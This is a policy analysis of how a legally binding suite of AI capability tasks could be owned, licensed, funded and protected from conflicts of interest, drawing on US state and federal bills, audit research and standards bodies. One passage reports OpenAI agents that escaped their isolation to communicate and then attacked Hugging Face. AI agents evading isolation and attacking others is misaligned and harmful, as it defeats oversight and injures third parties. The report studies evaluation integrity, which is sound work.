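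A grant supports work that the recipient has largely chosen. Under US federal grant rules, the recipient normally owns what it makes, and the government gets a free licence to use it for federal purposes. Grants suit research on new methods, such as ranking the difficulty of tasks too long for anyone to time. They suit a statutory test poorly, because the agency cannot order the recipient to test a particular model by a set date. Also, if an agency relies on published findings from a grant when it takes an action with the force of law, members of the public can request the research data behind them. Private tasks might qualify for one of the exceptions, but a custodian would not want to have to litigate the question.

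When a state licenses an independent verification organization (IVO), it certifies that the organization is fit to assess AI systems but buys nothing from it. The developer then usually hires and pays the IVO, which creates an obvious risk of biased results. The IVO uses its own tests and keeps ownership of them unless a law or contract provides otherwise. A private customer can also negotiate for ownership. OpenAI, for example, commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems from Epoch AI and owns them, and Epoch had to set aside a further group of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. For a binding suite, a licensing law would need to forbid such terms.

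### What the verification laws require

American legislators have mostly chosen licensing or something like it. Three states have enacted measures that create or require outside verifiers, and members of Congress have produced a bill and an earlier draft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because capabilities and good practice change and specialists can keep up more easily than a statute can. This is a serious argument, given how quickly task suites wear out.

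| Measure | Who chooses the verifier | Is assessment compulsory? | Provisions that affect test content |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | No | Applicants propose their own benchmarks |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | The developer hires an auditor, with no state designation | Yes, yearly from 2028, for large developers | Auditors' papers held by the state are exempt from public-records requests |
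| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs | No, it is a voluntary pilot | The state sets the risk standards |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | A Commerce Department official licenses IVOs and the developer retains one | Yes, at least every six months, for very large developers | Applicants propose their own benchmarks; IVO and developer both keep supporting materials |
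| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | The director of CAISI licenses IVOs and the developer retains one | Yes, twice a year, for large developers | Applicants propose their own benchmarks |

California has done the most to define the profession. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria and does not require developers to hire an IVO. Applicants must show expertise and independence and describe their methods. The statute has no rule on who owns the tests, but it requires the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses when writing its procedures for suspending an IVO. This would give the state some leverage over an organization that let private tasks leak. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry and bars unregistered auditors from the market, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party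 audits* explains.

Illinois went further with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to hire a competent third party every year to check whether they have complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor doesn't have to measure what a model can do, so it could approve a developer's paperwork without running any tasks. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that the audits' 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. That may be enough time to prepare for reviewing documents, but it's a short time to build and baseline a task suite.

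Connecticut has an experimental program to approve up to five organizations, followed by an evaluation with recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, so companies have some reason to volunteer.

The federal proposals come from the same two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Under their June draft, the director of CAISI would have licensed IVOs, and large developers would have had to retain them for "audits and assessments", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The director's post was empty or changing hands for much of 2026. The July bill gives the licensing job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the bill as turning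 one part of the draft into legislative text. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to committee on 23 July. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

The bill covers "very large" developers, meaning those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years. An applicant for a licence must submit its benchmarks and a plan for keeping them up to date, and the under secretary must revoke the licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. This rule is sensible for a test that stays useful for about a year, but it depends on officials who can tell a good suite from an outdated one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure.

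Both the draft and the bill would also produce several suites, which would make a single legal threshold unworkable. METR's revision of its suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the gap between two organizations' suites could easily be larger. Under a three-hour limit, a developer could hire whichever IVO's tasks put its model below the limit. The under secretary could probably prevent this by regulation, since the bill lets the office set minimum requirements for assessments, and those could include running a common government-owned suite. The IVOs would then compete on how well they ran and scored the tasks.

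The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could cause more trouble because it requires each developer and each IVO to keep the unredacted assessment report "and materials supporting the report" for at least five years. Read literally, this might oblige a developer to keep a copy of the private tasks that its model had just attempted. The drafters presumably had interview notes and company documents in mind. The bill and the Illinois act both let developers impose security rules on their inspectors, but their assessment provisions have no rule to keep an evaluator's tests from the developer. A law that relied on private tasks would have to add such a rule.

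### When a contractor fails, changes owners or loses a rebid

American school testing has produced examples of all three. In February 2016, Tennessee's new online exams broke down on the first day, and the contractor, Measurement Inc., delivered the replacement paper tests late. The state ended the contract in April, cancelled that year's exams for grades three to eight, and hired Questar that summer. Educational Testing Service bought Questar the following year, and after more online failures in 2018 the state put the work out to bid again. Pearson took over in 2019, becoming the state's third contractor in about four years. AI systems' abilities can change much more in that time than schoolchildren's reading ability does.

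A change of ownership can suddenly give an evaluator a conflict of interest. In February 2025 the US AI institute, later renamed CAISI, chose Scale AI as its first approved outside evaluator. Scale ranked models on private test sets and also sold training data to developers. Four months later, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, and Google and OpenAI began to withdraw their business. If Scale had held a binding suite, Meta's competitors would have had good reason to refuse the test. A nonprofit such as METR is harder to buy, but a developer can achieve much the same effect by hiring away its key staff.

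An evaluation organization could also go bankrupt. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, more than a thousand listed companies had to find new auditors. They could do so because each company kept its own books, which a new auditor could read. If an evaluation organization failed, developers would still have their models, but the tasks, the scoring programs and the records of how long humans took on each task might be lost. A successor would then have to rebuild them, and by the time it finished, the length of task the best models can complete would have doubled several times.

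A licensed IVO could also lose its business to a change in federal law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic risk, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the intended targets. An IVO that had hired staff for the Illinois market might have to lay many of them off. An early version of California's SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made each designation last three years, with an option to renew. The enacted law sets no term, so an IVO can be less sure how long its investment in a suite will pay off.

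### Keeping the tasks through a change of contractor

The simplest protection is for the government to own each task from the day it is written. The contract should cover everything needed to repeat a measurement: instructions, files, scoring programs, human times, failed attempts, scaffolds and records of past runs. Contractors should deliver these to a government repository every week or so, because a contractor in trouble may never make the final delivery. Utah benefited from owning the school exam questions its contractor had developed, because it could lease them to Florida while Florida wrote its own.

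State ownership has two drawbacks. Once the state holds the tasks, they may fall under public-records laws, so the statute needs an exemption that plainly covers test content. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act exempt auditors' papers and supporting materials held by officials, and those exemptions could serve as models. The state may also own a suite that it can't operate. Some models' scores fell when METR moved its tasks to Inspect, even though METR understood those tasks better than anyone. A regulator should therefore have its own staff rebuild the suite from the repository at regular intervals and repeat an old measurement. If they can't reproduce the result within the expected margin, the state lacks something it needs to run the suite properly.

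Escrow is a weaker arrangement for material the contractor will not sell, such as tasks it wrote before the contract. A neutral company holds a copy and releases it if the contractor goes bankrupt, breaches the agreement or changes owners. The bankruptcy clause needs careful drafting, because American bankruptcy courts often refuse to enforce clauses that take rights away from a company merely because it has become insolvent. Escrow agents also tend to store files without checking them, so the agreement should require someone to test that they run. The extra copy also increases the risk of a leak.

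Neither ownership nor escrow transfers a contractor's experience, so the government also needs contracts that overlap. Two organizations could each maintain half the suite under four-year contracts that start two years apart. When one contract ended, the other organization would still have two years left and would know how the whole system works. Extending each contract by six months to cover the handover would add about an eighth to its cost.

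During the handover, both teams should run the same models on the old tasks and the new ones. Otherwise, the legal threshold would shift with every change of contractor. Open-weight models are useful because they don't change and nobody can withdraw them, whereas developers retire closed models after a year or two. But open-weight models usually trail the frontier by some months, so the comparison is least certain near the top of the scale.

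US procurement rules provide some of this already. A standard clause for essential services requires an outgoing contractor to help its successor for up to 90 days, and another lets the agency extend the old contract for up to six months. The agency will probably need both. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide. The new contract is usually on hold until then, and at the current pace the frontier would nearly double in 100 days.

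People who leave will still remember the tasks. A contract can bar them from working for a developer for a year, but that may be hard to enforce, particularly in California, which generally does not enforce such restrictions on employees. Because a suite has a short life, most of what the old team remembers will soon be useless if the new contractor replaces the tasks on schedule.

### Federally funded research centers

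Ordinary contracting lets a government change suppliers but causes regular disruption. The federally funded research and development center is an American form of contract that gives up most competition between suppliers in exchange for stability. The Federation of American Scientists wants to place these centers between the developers and the security agencies.

Under the federal acquisition rules, such a center exists to meet a long-term research need that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. A university, a nonprofit or another independent organization runs it, sometimes as a separate unit of a large company. The center gets unusually wide access to government and company data. In return, it must act independently, disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency, and not compete with private firms for other federal work. Each agreement lasts up to five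 years, and the sponsor can renew it only after reviewing whether it still needs the center.

For a binding suite, the greatest advantage is that the operator can be replaced without rebuilding the institution. In 2017 a Honeywell subsidiary took over Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons center, from Lockheed Martin after a transition of about four months. The buildings, the records and most of the staff remained. If a suite held this way lost its contractor, the people who understood it would still be in their jobs. The center could also pay more than the civil service, since its staff are not federal employees, though it could hardly match developers' salaries.

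These centers are slow to set up. NIST announced in April 2013 that it intended to sponsor one for cybersecurity and awarded the contract to MITRE in September 2014. That took 17 months, longer than a suite with tenfold headroom would last. NIST still sponsors that center, and CAISI is part of NIST, so adding the suite to the center's work might be much quicker, if the job fits the center's official purpose.

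The lack of competition is a lasting drawback. A center that falls behind on agents won't lose its contract at the next annual review, and its sponsor may have no other team to compare it with. MITRE and its counterparts have decades of experience in security engineering, but no public record comparable to METR's in building long agent tasks. They would probably have to hire from the same small pool as everyone else, or subcontract task writing to the organizations already doing it.

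## How much does it bias a test when its keeper depends on the firms tested?

Nobody appears to have measured this bias in AI evaluations. Doing so requires comparing the test result with a second, trustworthy measurement of the same model, which rarely exists. Economists have measured the bias in other industries, and their best evidence comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

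Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, can lose it over a false report, and can audit the same plant for at most three years running. But each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

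Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half, or about half, of 473 plants. For two years, these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

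At plants still under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just below it. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Average pollution at the plants under the new arrangement then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants reduced their emissions. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them, so the drop in false reports did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

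Because Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, the trial can't show what random assignment would achieve without the repeat visits. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat visits alone would do little while plants chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Gujarat already had certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, and these had not kept the auditors honest, which is discouraging for licensing schemes.

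### When a rating agency changed its customers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default. Moody's charged investors for its ratings until 1970, when it began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds for different customers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. The increase came only in bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

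The shift is modest, and not everyone regards it as bias. Bonsall (2014) found in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner. He argues that a contract with the issuer gives the agency private information it would not otherwise get. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, also defends the issuer-pays model, noting that even in the 2008 financial crisis, higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones.

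This defence may be right about bonds, but it would not help a binding suite much. An agency can rank borrowers correctly and still rate all of them slightly too high, and investors can allow for that once they know about it. A legal threshold depends on the level of the score, so scoring every developer slightly too leniently would let some models escape a duty even if the ranking were correct.

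### What carries over to a test that a machine scores

An auditor in Gujarat could write down a number without taking a reading. Inventing a result would be much harder with a task suite, because a program marks most tasks and every run leaves a log, so a false-report rate near 29% seems unlikely. But staff would have the same discretion as a government's testers over how to prepare tests and handle doubtful runs, and a custodian that depended on a developer could use that discretion to be lenient.

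Even slight leniency would matter. The agent in the earlier worked example had a horizon of 128 minutes, with α at 4.2 and β at 0.6. If the testers prepare it a little less thoroughly and its success rate on tasks of that length falls from 50% to 43%, α falls by 0.3 and the horizon drops to about 91 minutes. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the developer gains nearly two months, which could be enough to release a model before a duty applies to it.

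Repeat checks would at least be easier than in Gujarat. METR's evaluations involve roughly a thousand runs per model, and a second team could redo 200 of them, drawn at random. On tasks the model passes about half the time, chance would typically put the two teams about five percentage points apart, so a seven-point shortfall on one model could easily be bad luck. The same shortfall across five models would be hard to explain by chance. The second team could also re-score the existing logs, which avoids chance variation between runs but would not reveal halfhearted preparation. Neither check would reveal a biased choice of tasks, because both would use the same tasks.

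### FrontierMath

The best-documented conflict of interest in AI testing involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it under confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not even to discuss the problems by email. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had both the questions and the solutions to most of them, but most of the mathematicians apparently believed that only Epoch would see their work.

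On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. A new version of Epoch's paper appeared the same day with a line thanking OpenAI for its support. More details came out the next month in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Besiroglu also mentioned a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch's lead mathematician said at about the same time that this set was still in development, and that Epoch couldn't vouch for the 25% until it had run its own test.

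Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems, and Epoch needed its written permission to share them with anyone else. For 50 of them, OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Epoch also admitted that the contract had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

It is much less clear that OpenAI's access raised its scores. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Epoch got about 10% when it tested o3 itself in April 2025, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed. But OpenAI said it had tuned the model for speed, so the two figures may describe slightly different systems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* has a better comparison, on an extra set of 48 even harder problems. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of these, and Epoch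 held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five that Epoch had held back. That is 25% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 11% of those it had, the opposite of what training on the answers would produce. Eight problems are too few to settle the matter. A developer can also benefit without training on a test, by scoring many experimental models on it and keeping the changes that help.

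In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and OpenAI still had exclusive access to some of the set. In a binding suite, such access would be unfair even if nobody cheated. The company with the solutions could find an error in the answer key and dispute its score, while its competitors would have no way of knowing the key was wrong.

Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) accepts that the arrangement reduced confidence in OpenAI's results. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, to give all AI companies equal access (for instance, by letting any of them pay for it), and to name its funders to contributors from the start and to the public on release. Epoch AI's *Support us* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more. These rules are sensible, but Epoch made them after signing the FrontierMath contract, and OpenAI kept the problems it had already received.

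### METR's free credits

METR is stricter about money. It is funded mainly by donations, with some support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* describes an earlier, looser rule that let individual employees donate if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of METR's funding. METR does accept model access and a large amount of free usage from developers.

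That free usage drew attention in August 2026. The month before, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what had happened and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They used AI agents for much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts, which took roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. According to Stan, the model they used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

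OpenAI's control over the terms was probably a bigger problem than the credits. It chose the dates the investigation would cover, could remove non-public information from the report, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. But after they raised questions and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice with more data. The investigators say that, apart from cases they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

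In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their findings. This may be the most direct evidence so far that reliance on access influences an AI evaluator. A numerical score leaves less room to soften a finding than a written report does, but someone still has to judge borderline runs.

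By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally charges client companies a market rate, because evaluators deserve fair pay and better mechanisms do not exist yet. Apollo does not accept fees that depend on the result, or other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. An evaluator with a paid contract can hold the company to its terms, whereas METR has access largely as a favor. But Apollo depends on repeat business from the companies it evaluates.

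### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges, including access to models before release. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings arose almost at once, along with doubts about whether evaluators would get enough information and time. Embedding could help a custodian because someone inside the company is more likely to notice if the model under test isn't the one the company plans to sell.

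Embedding evaluators also means that they work every day beside the people whose product they are testing. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results show that better incentives can overcome a good deal of bias, but the auditors in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might spend that long at a firm in the first week.

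An evaluator also depends on what the developer's employees are willing to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to the evaluator METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

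The public accounts do not show who is right, but the effect on an evaluator could be similar either way, because employees who can't tell which conversations might get them dismissed will say less. A law that created a binding suite could name the people in each company who deal with the custodian, list what they may disclose and protect them from dismissal for disclosing it. Companies would object that this exposes trade secrets, and the list would have to be fairly specific to satisfy them.

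### Shares, colleagues and friends

Ownership can bias a judgment even when no one pays a fee. Berkshire Hathaway and another investor together held about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's rated companies in which the two investors had important investments more favorably than S&P did, and that the difference grew with the size and length of the investment. This evidence concerns large shareholders. An employee with a few shares in a developer has less influence over a result, but those shares could still be worth more than several years' salary.

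Many evaluators come from the companies they test. Barnes, who founded METR, once worked at OpenAI. She sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce her conflict of interest. She has said that she signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left, though lawyers later told her it was probably unenforceable. People also move in the other direction. One of Epoch's founders left to start Apollo Research, and Besiroglu and three colleagues left to start Mechanize, which makes data for training AI to automate work. These moves aren't improper, but they mean that testers and developers are often former or possible future colleagues, and a register of interests can't capture their friendships. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that financial auditors have detailed rules about such ties and AI evaluators don't.

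### Developers pay, someone else chooses

A levy is the obvious remedy for a tester's financial dependence on the firms it tests. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay fees in advance into a common fund, based on the number and complexity of the assessments they need. An administrator independent of the companies and the evaluators would choose who does each assessment. The administrator would pay for each completed stage of work, whatever the result, and would not need to see the findings. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. American listed companies already pay a similar compulsory fee to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors.

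For a binding suite, the fund should also pay for using the models. If it had bought METR's $400,000 of credits, OpenAI would have received the money, but METR would not have accepted a gift. OpenAI also gave the investigators unusually high usage limits, which may not be for sale, so the law would have to require those separately. The law would also have to require access to information, because developers that no longer choose their evaluator may volunteer less if Bonsall is right that agencies learn more from issuers who are their customers.

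A levy still leaves the custodian dependent on the industry as a whole. A handful of developers would pay most of it, and they could lobby together to reduce it. Drug companies have paid fees toward the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the industry whenever the fees come up for renewal. A custodian that did the same might agree to test faster than it should. Meta tried to protect its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts, by putting $130 million into an irrevocable trust, but the board still relies on Meta to add money. A fee formula written into the statute would probably be safer than negotiated fees or a trust, if the fee rises as tasks get longer.

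Random assignment is harder to copy. The Gujarat study had 34 to 42 audit firms working in its sample each year, whereas only a few organizations could run week-long agent tasks. Fewer still know enough biology to test for bioweapons, and a lottery might give that job to a cybersecurity company. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee choose among qualified bidders and rotate the work when several qualify. Developers could object to a choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise. A single custodian would have no organizations to rotate, but it could still assign its staff to models at random.

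### Rules for the people who run the test

A ban on owning shares in developers should cover everyone who prepares, runs or scores a test, and probably their spouses. Former employees may hold shares in a private company that they can sell only when the company arranges it, so an immediate ban would shut out some of the people who best know how to get good work out of a model. The custodian could instead require them to sell at the first opportunity and keep them off that company's tests until they do. The ban would also need to exempt diversified funds, since most pensions include some Google or Microsoft stock.

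*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for lenient terms. The FrontierMath case shows why disclosure rules should also void any contract clause that hides a funder. The rules should cover free credits and any right to edit a report as well. Disclosure is easy, but it doesn't change anyone's incentives. Readers who learn of a conflict can treat a result with suspicion, but a regulator would have little basis for adding, say, 20% to a model's time horizon because the testers used to work for its developer.

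Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. For new recruits, the custodian could limit the rule to tests of their former employer, so that it can still use their skills on other tests. For leavers, a ban on working for a developer may again be hard to enforce. The custodian could instead keep them on full pay for a year without giving them access to new tasks. If a team of 200 earned $250,000 each and 20 of them left every year, this would cost $5 million a year, a tenth of the payroll. Even then, somebody with a large enough offer could resign and go straight to a developer.

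## Could a standards body own the suite?

Many product laws already rely on tests written by standards bodies. A toymaker in the EU usually shows that a toy is safe by testing it against a European standard for flammability and small parts. A legislature could treat AI agents the same way and have a standards body hold the suite. These bodies tend to last. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, dates from 1947, and an election or a takeover is unlikely to close it. But standards bodies normally write their tests in committees that include the industry concerned, and then publish them.

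### How ISO makes a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, and a project starts when they vote to accept a proposal. A working group of experts writes a draft, which its parent committee circulates for comment. After revisions, the draft goes to all of ISO's national members, who have 12 weeks to comment and vote. It passes if two-thirds of the members active on the committee vote in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the comments lead to technical changes, members have eight weeks to vote on a final draft before ISO publishes the standard. Members review the published standard at least every five years.

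Company employees often draft much of a standard, since they know the products and their employers can pay for years of meetings. AI developers already take part. After NIST published an outline for a standard on AI testing in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, responded with *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), which recommended an appendix on advanced general-purpose models and pointed NIST to the forum's own technical reports. The forum's members know a great deal about running their models, but if the draft standard contained the tasks, they would see them before their own models were tested on them.

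Consensus also lets a group of developers delay a strict standard without having the votes to defeat it, because ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest.

ISO's procedure is slow even when nobody objects. On the full route, the initial vote takes up to 12 weeks, the committee's comment period at least eight, and the two later votes another 20. That adds up to 40 weeks, or about nine months, not counting time to write the standard. At the current pace, the frontier horizon would rise almost sixfold in that time, so a suite that started with tenfold headroom would have less than twofold left when ISO published it.

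### JTC 21 and the AI Act

The best evidence on how long AI standards take to write comes from Europe. CEN and CENELEC, which bring together 34 national standards bodies, agreed in 2023 to write standards supporting the AI Act, mainly its rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. They gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). The dates below come from a timeline published by the Council of the EU.

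| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards | 0 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act | 14 |
| April 2025 | First deadline | 23 |
| Late 2025 | First mature drafts ready for public consultation | 29–31 |
| August 2026 | Second deadline, and the Act's original date for high-risk duties | 39 |
| Second half of 2026 | Projected delivery of the first standards | 38–43 |

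In the month of the first deadline, Euronews (2025) reported that the standards would not be ready until 2026 and that the Commission might turn to temporary alternatives. At the current pace, a suite with tenfold headroom lasts about half as long as the original 23 months, and the 16-month extension alone was longer than that. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, after a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then can companies that follow the standard be legally presumed to comply.

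Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated arguments among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules. He writes that the delays put the law's timetable in question. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start of the high-risk duties depend on whether the standards were ready.

CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by narrowing participation. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active on the committee, JTC 21, would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Standards could also be published directly after a favorable public enquiry, without the usual final vote. An organization had already questioned the Commission, in a case before the European Ombudsman, about the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC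 21.

A standard on time horizons would probably take less time than this record suggests. JTC 21 had to cover a whole law, and started 14 months before the EU published the final text. Smith also attributes the delay to the committee's limited resources and to requirements that had no counterpart in existing international work. A standard on one kind of test would be a much smaller job. ISO and CEN can also publish workshop agreements, which skip the national ballots and can be ready within a year, about as long as one suite lasts.

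The EU had independent experts write a Code of Practice for frontier models rather than wait for the standards committee. They finished in about ten months, and the Commission endorsed the code as a way for developers to show compliance until standards exist.

### Standardize the method, keep the tasks elsewhere

These delays matter less if the standard covers only the method. A method standard would specify how many people attempt each task, what qualifications they need and how failed attempts are treated. It would also set the number of runs per model, the hours of preparation, the formula for the horizon and the contents of the report. It could require each new suite to keep a certain number of old tasks, so that a change of suite does not shift the legal threshold unnoticed. Most of these rules could remain in use for several generations of tasks, and all of them benefit from public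 criticism. For example, a developer that thinks the rule on cheated runs is unfair can object before the rule is applied to its own model.

The tasks need to be kept secret. Such content would fit badly into a European standard, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest required access to several harmonised standards, which form part of EU law.

ISO already separates stable rules from frequently changing content in its standard for currency codes. The standard sets out how the three-letter codes work, and SIX, a Swiss financial company, maintains the list as countries adopt or abandon currencies, so a code can change without a new vote on the whole standard. A standard for time horizons could likewise require testers to use the current suite from a named custodian. But a custodian could make a secret suite harder or easier without outsiders noticing, whereas anyone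 can spot a mistake in the public list of currency codes. The standard would therefore need to limit what the custodian may change and require someone else to check each new suite.

A common method would not make different suites interchangeable, so a law with one threshold would still need one suite or a tested way to convert scores between suites.

### What already exists on the method side

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, issued AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce, the nonprofit AI evaluator that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 in *Governance* as a "standard and checklist" for independent evaluations. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 requires that evaluators be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore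 unexpected results, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work.

Most of that would suit a binding suite, and a statute could copy the provisions on access and time almost directly. The evaluator's control over methods is harder to include, because if each evaluator chooses its own scaffold and scoring rules, a three-hour threshold means something different for each developer. A law could fix the method for the official figure and leave evaluators free to investigate further and publish what they find.

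AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have had a mixed reception. Kalkar and colleagues call its guidance on financial conflicts strong, especially the rule that people stay out of an evaluation if they or an immediate relative directly own shares in the company. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's twelve member organizations have close ties to the industry through their donors and staff. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1 for omitting recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and for requiring disclosure of a competitor's ownership without expressly barring a competitor's control. Pending job offers seem the most serious omission for a custodian, because an offer can be worth more than the shareholdings the rules cover. A custodian could close these gaps in its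 own staff contracts without waiting for a new version of AEF-1.

CAISI's draft, NIST AI 800-2, comes closer to a measurement procedure. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results, for language models and agents. It is voluntary and covers only tests that run and score automatically, so the open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 suite would need other guidance. In a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University sent CAISI their findings on how reliably agents perform, which an average success rate can hide.

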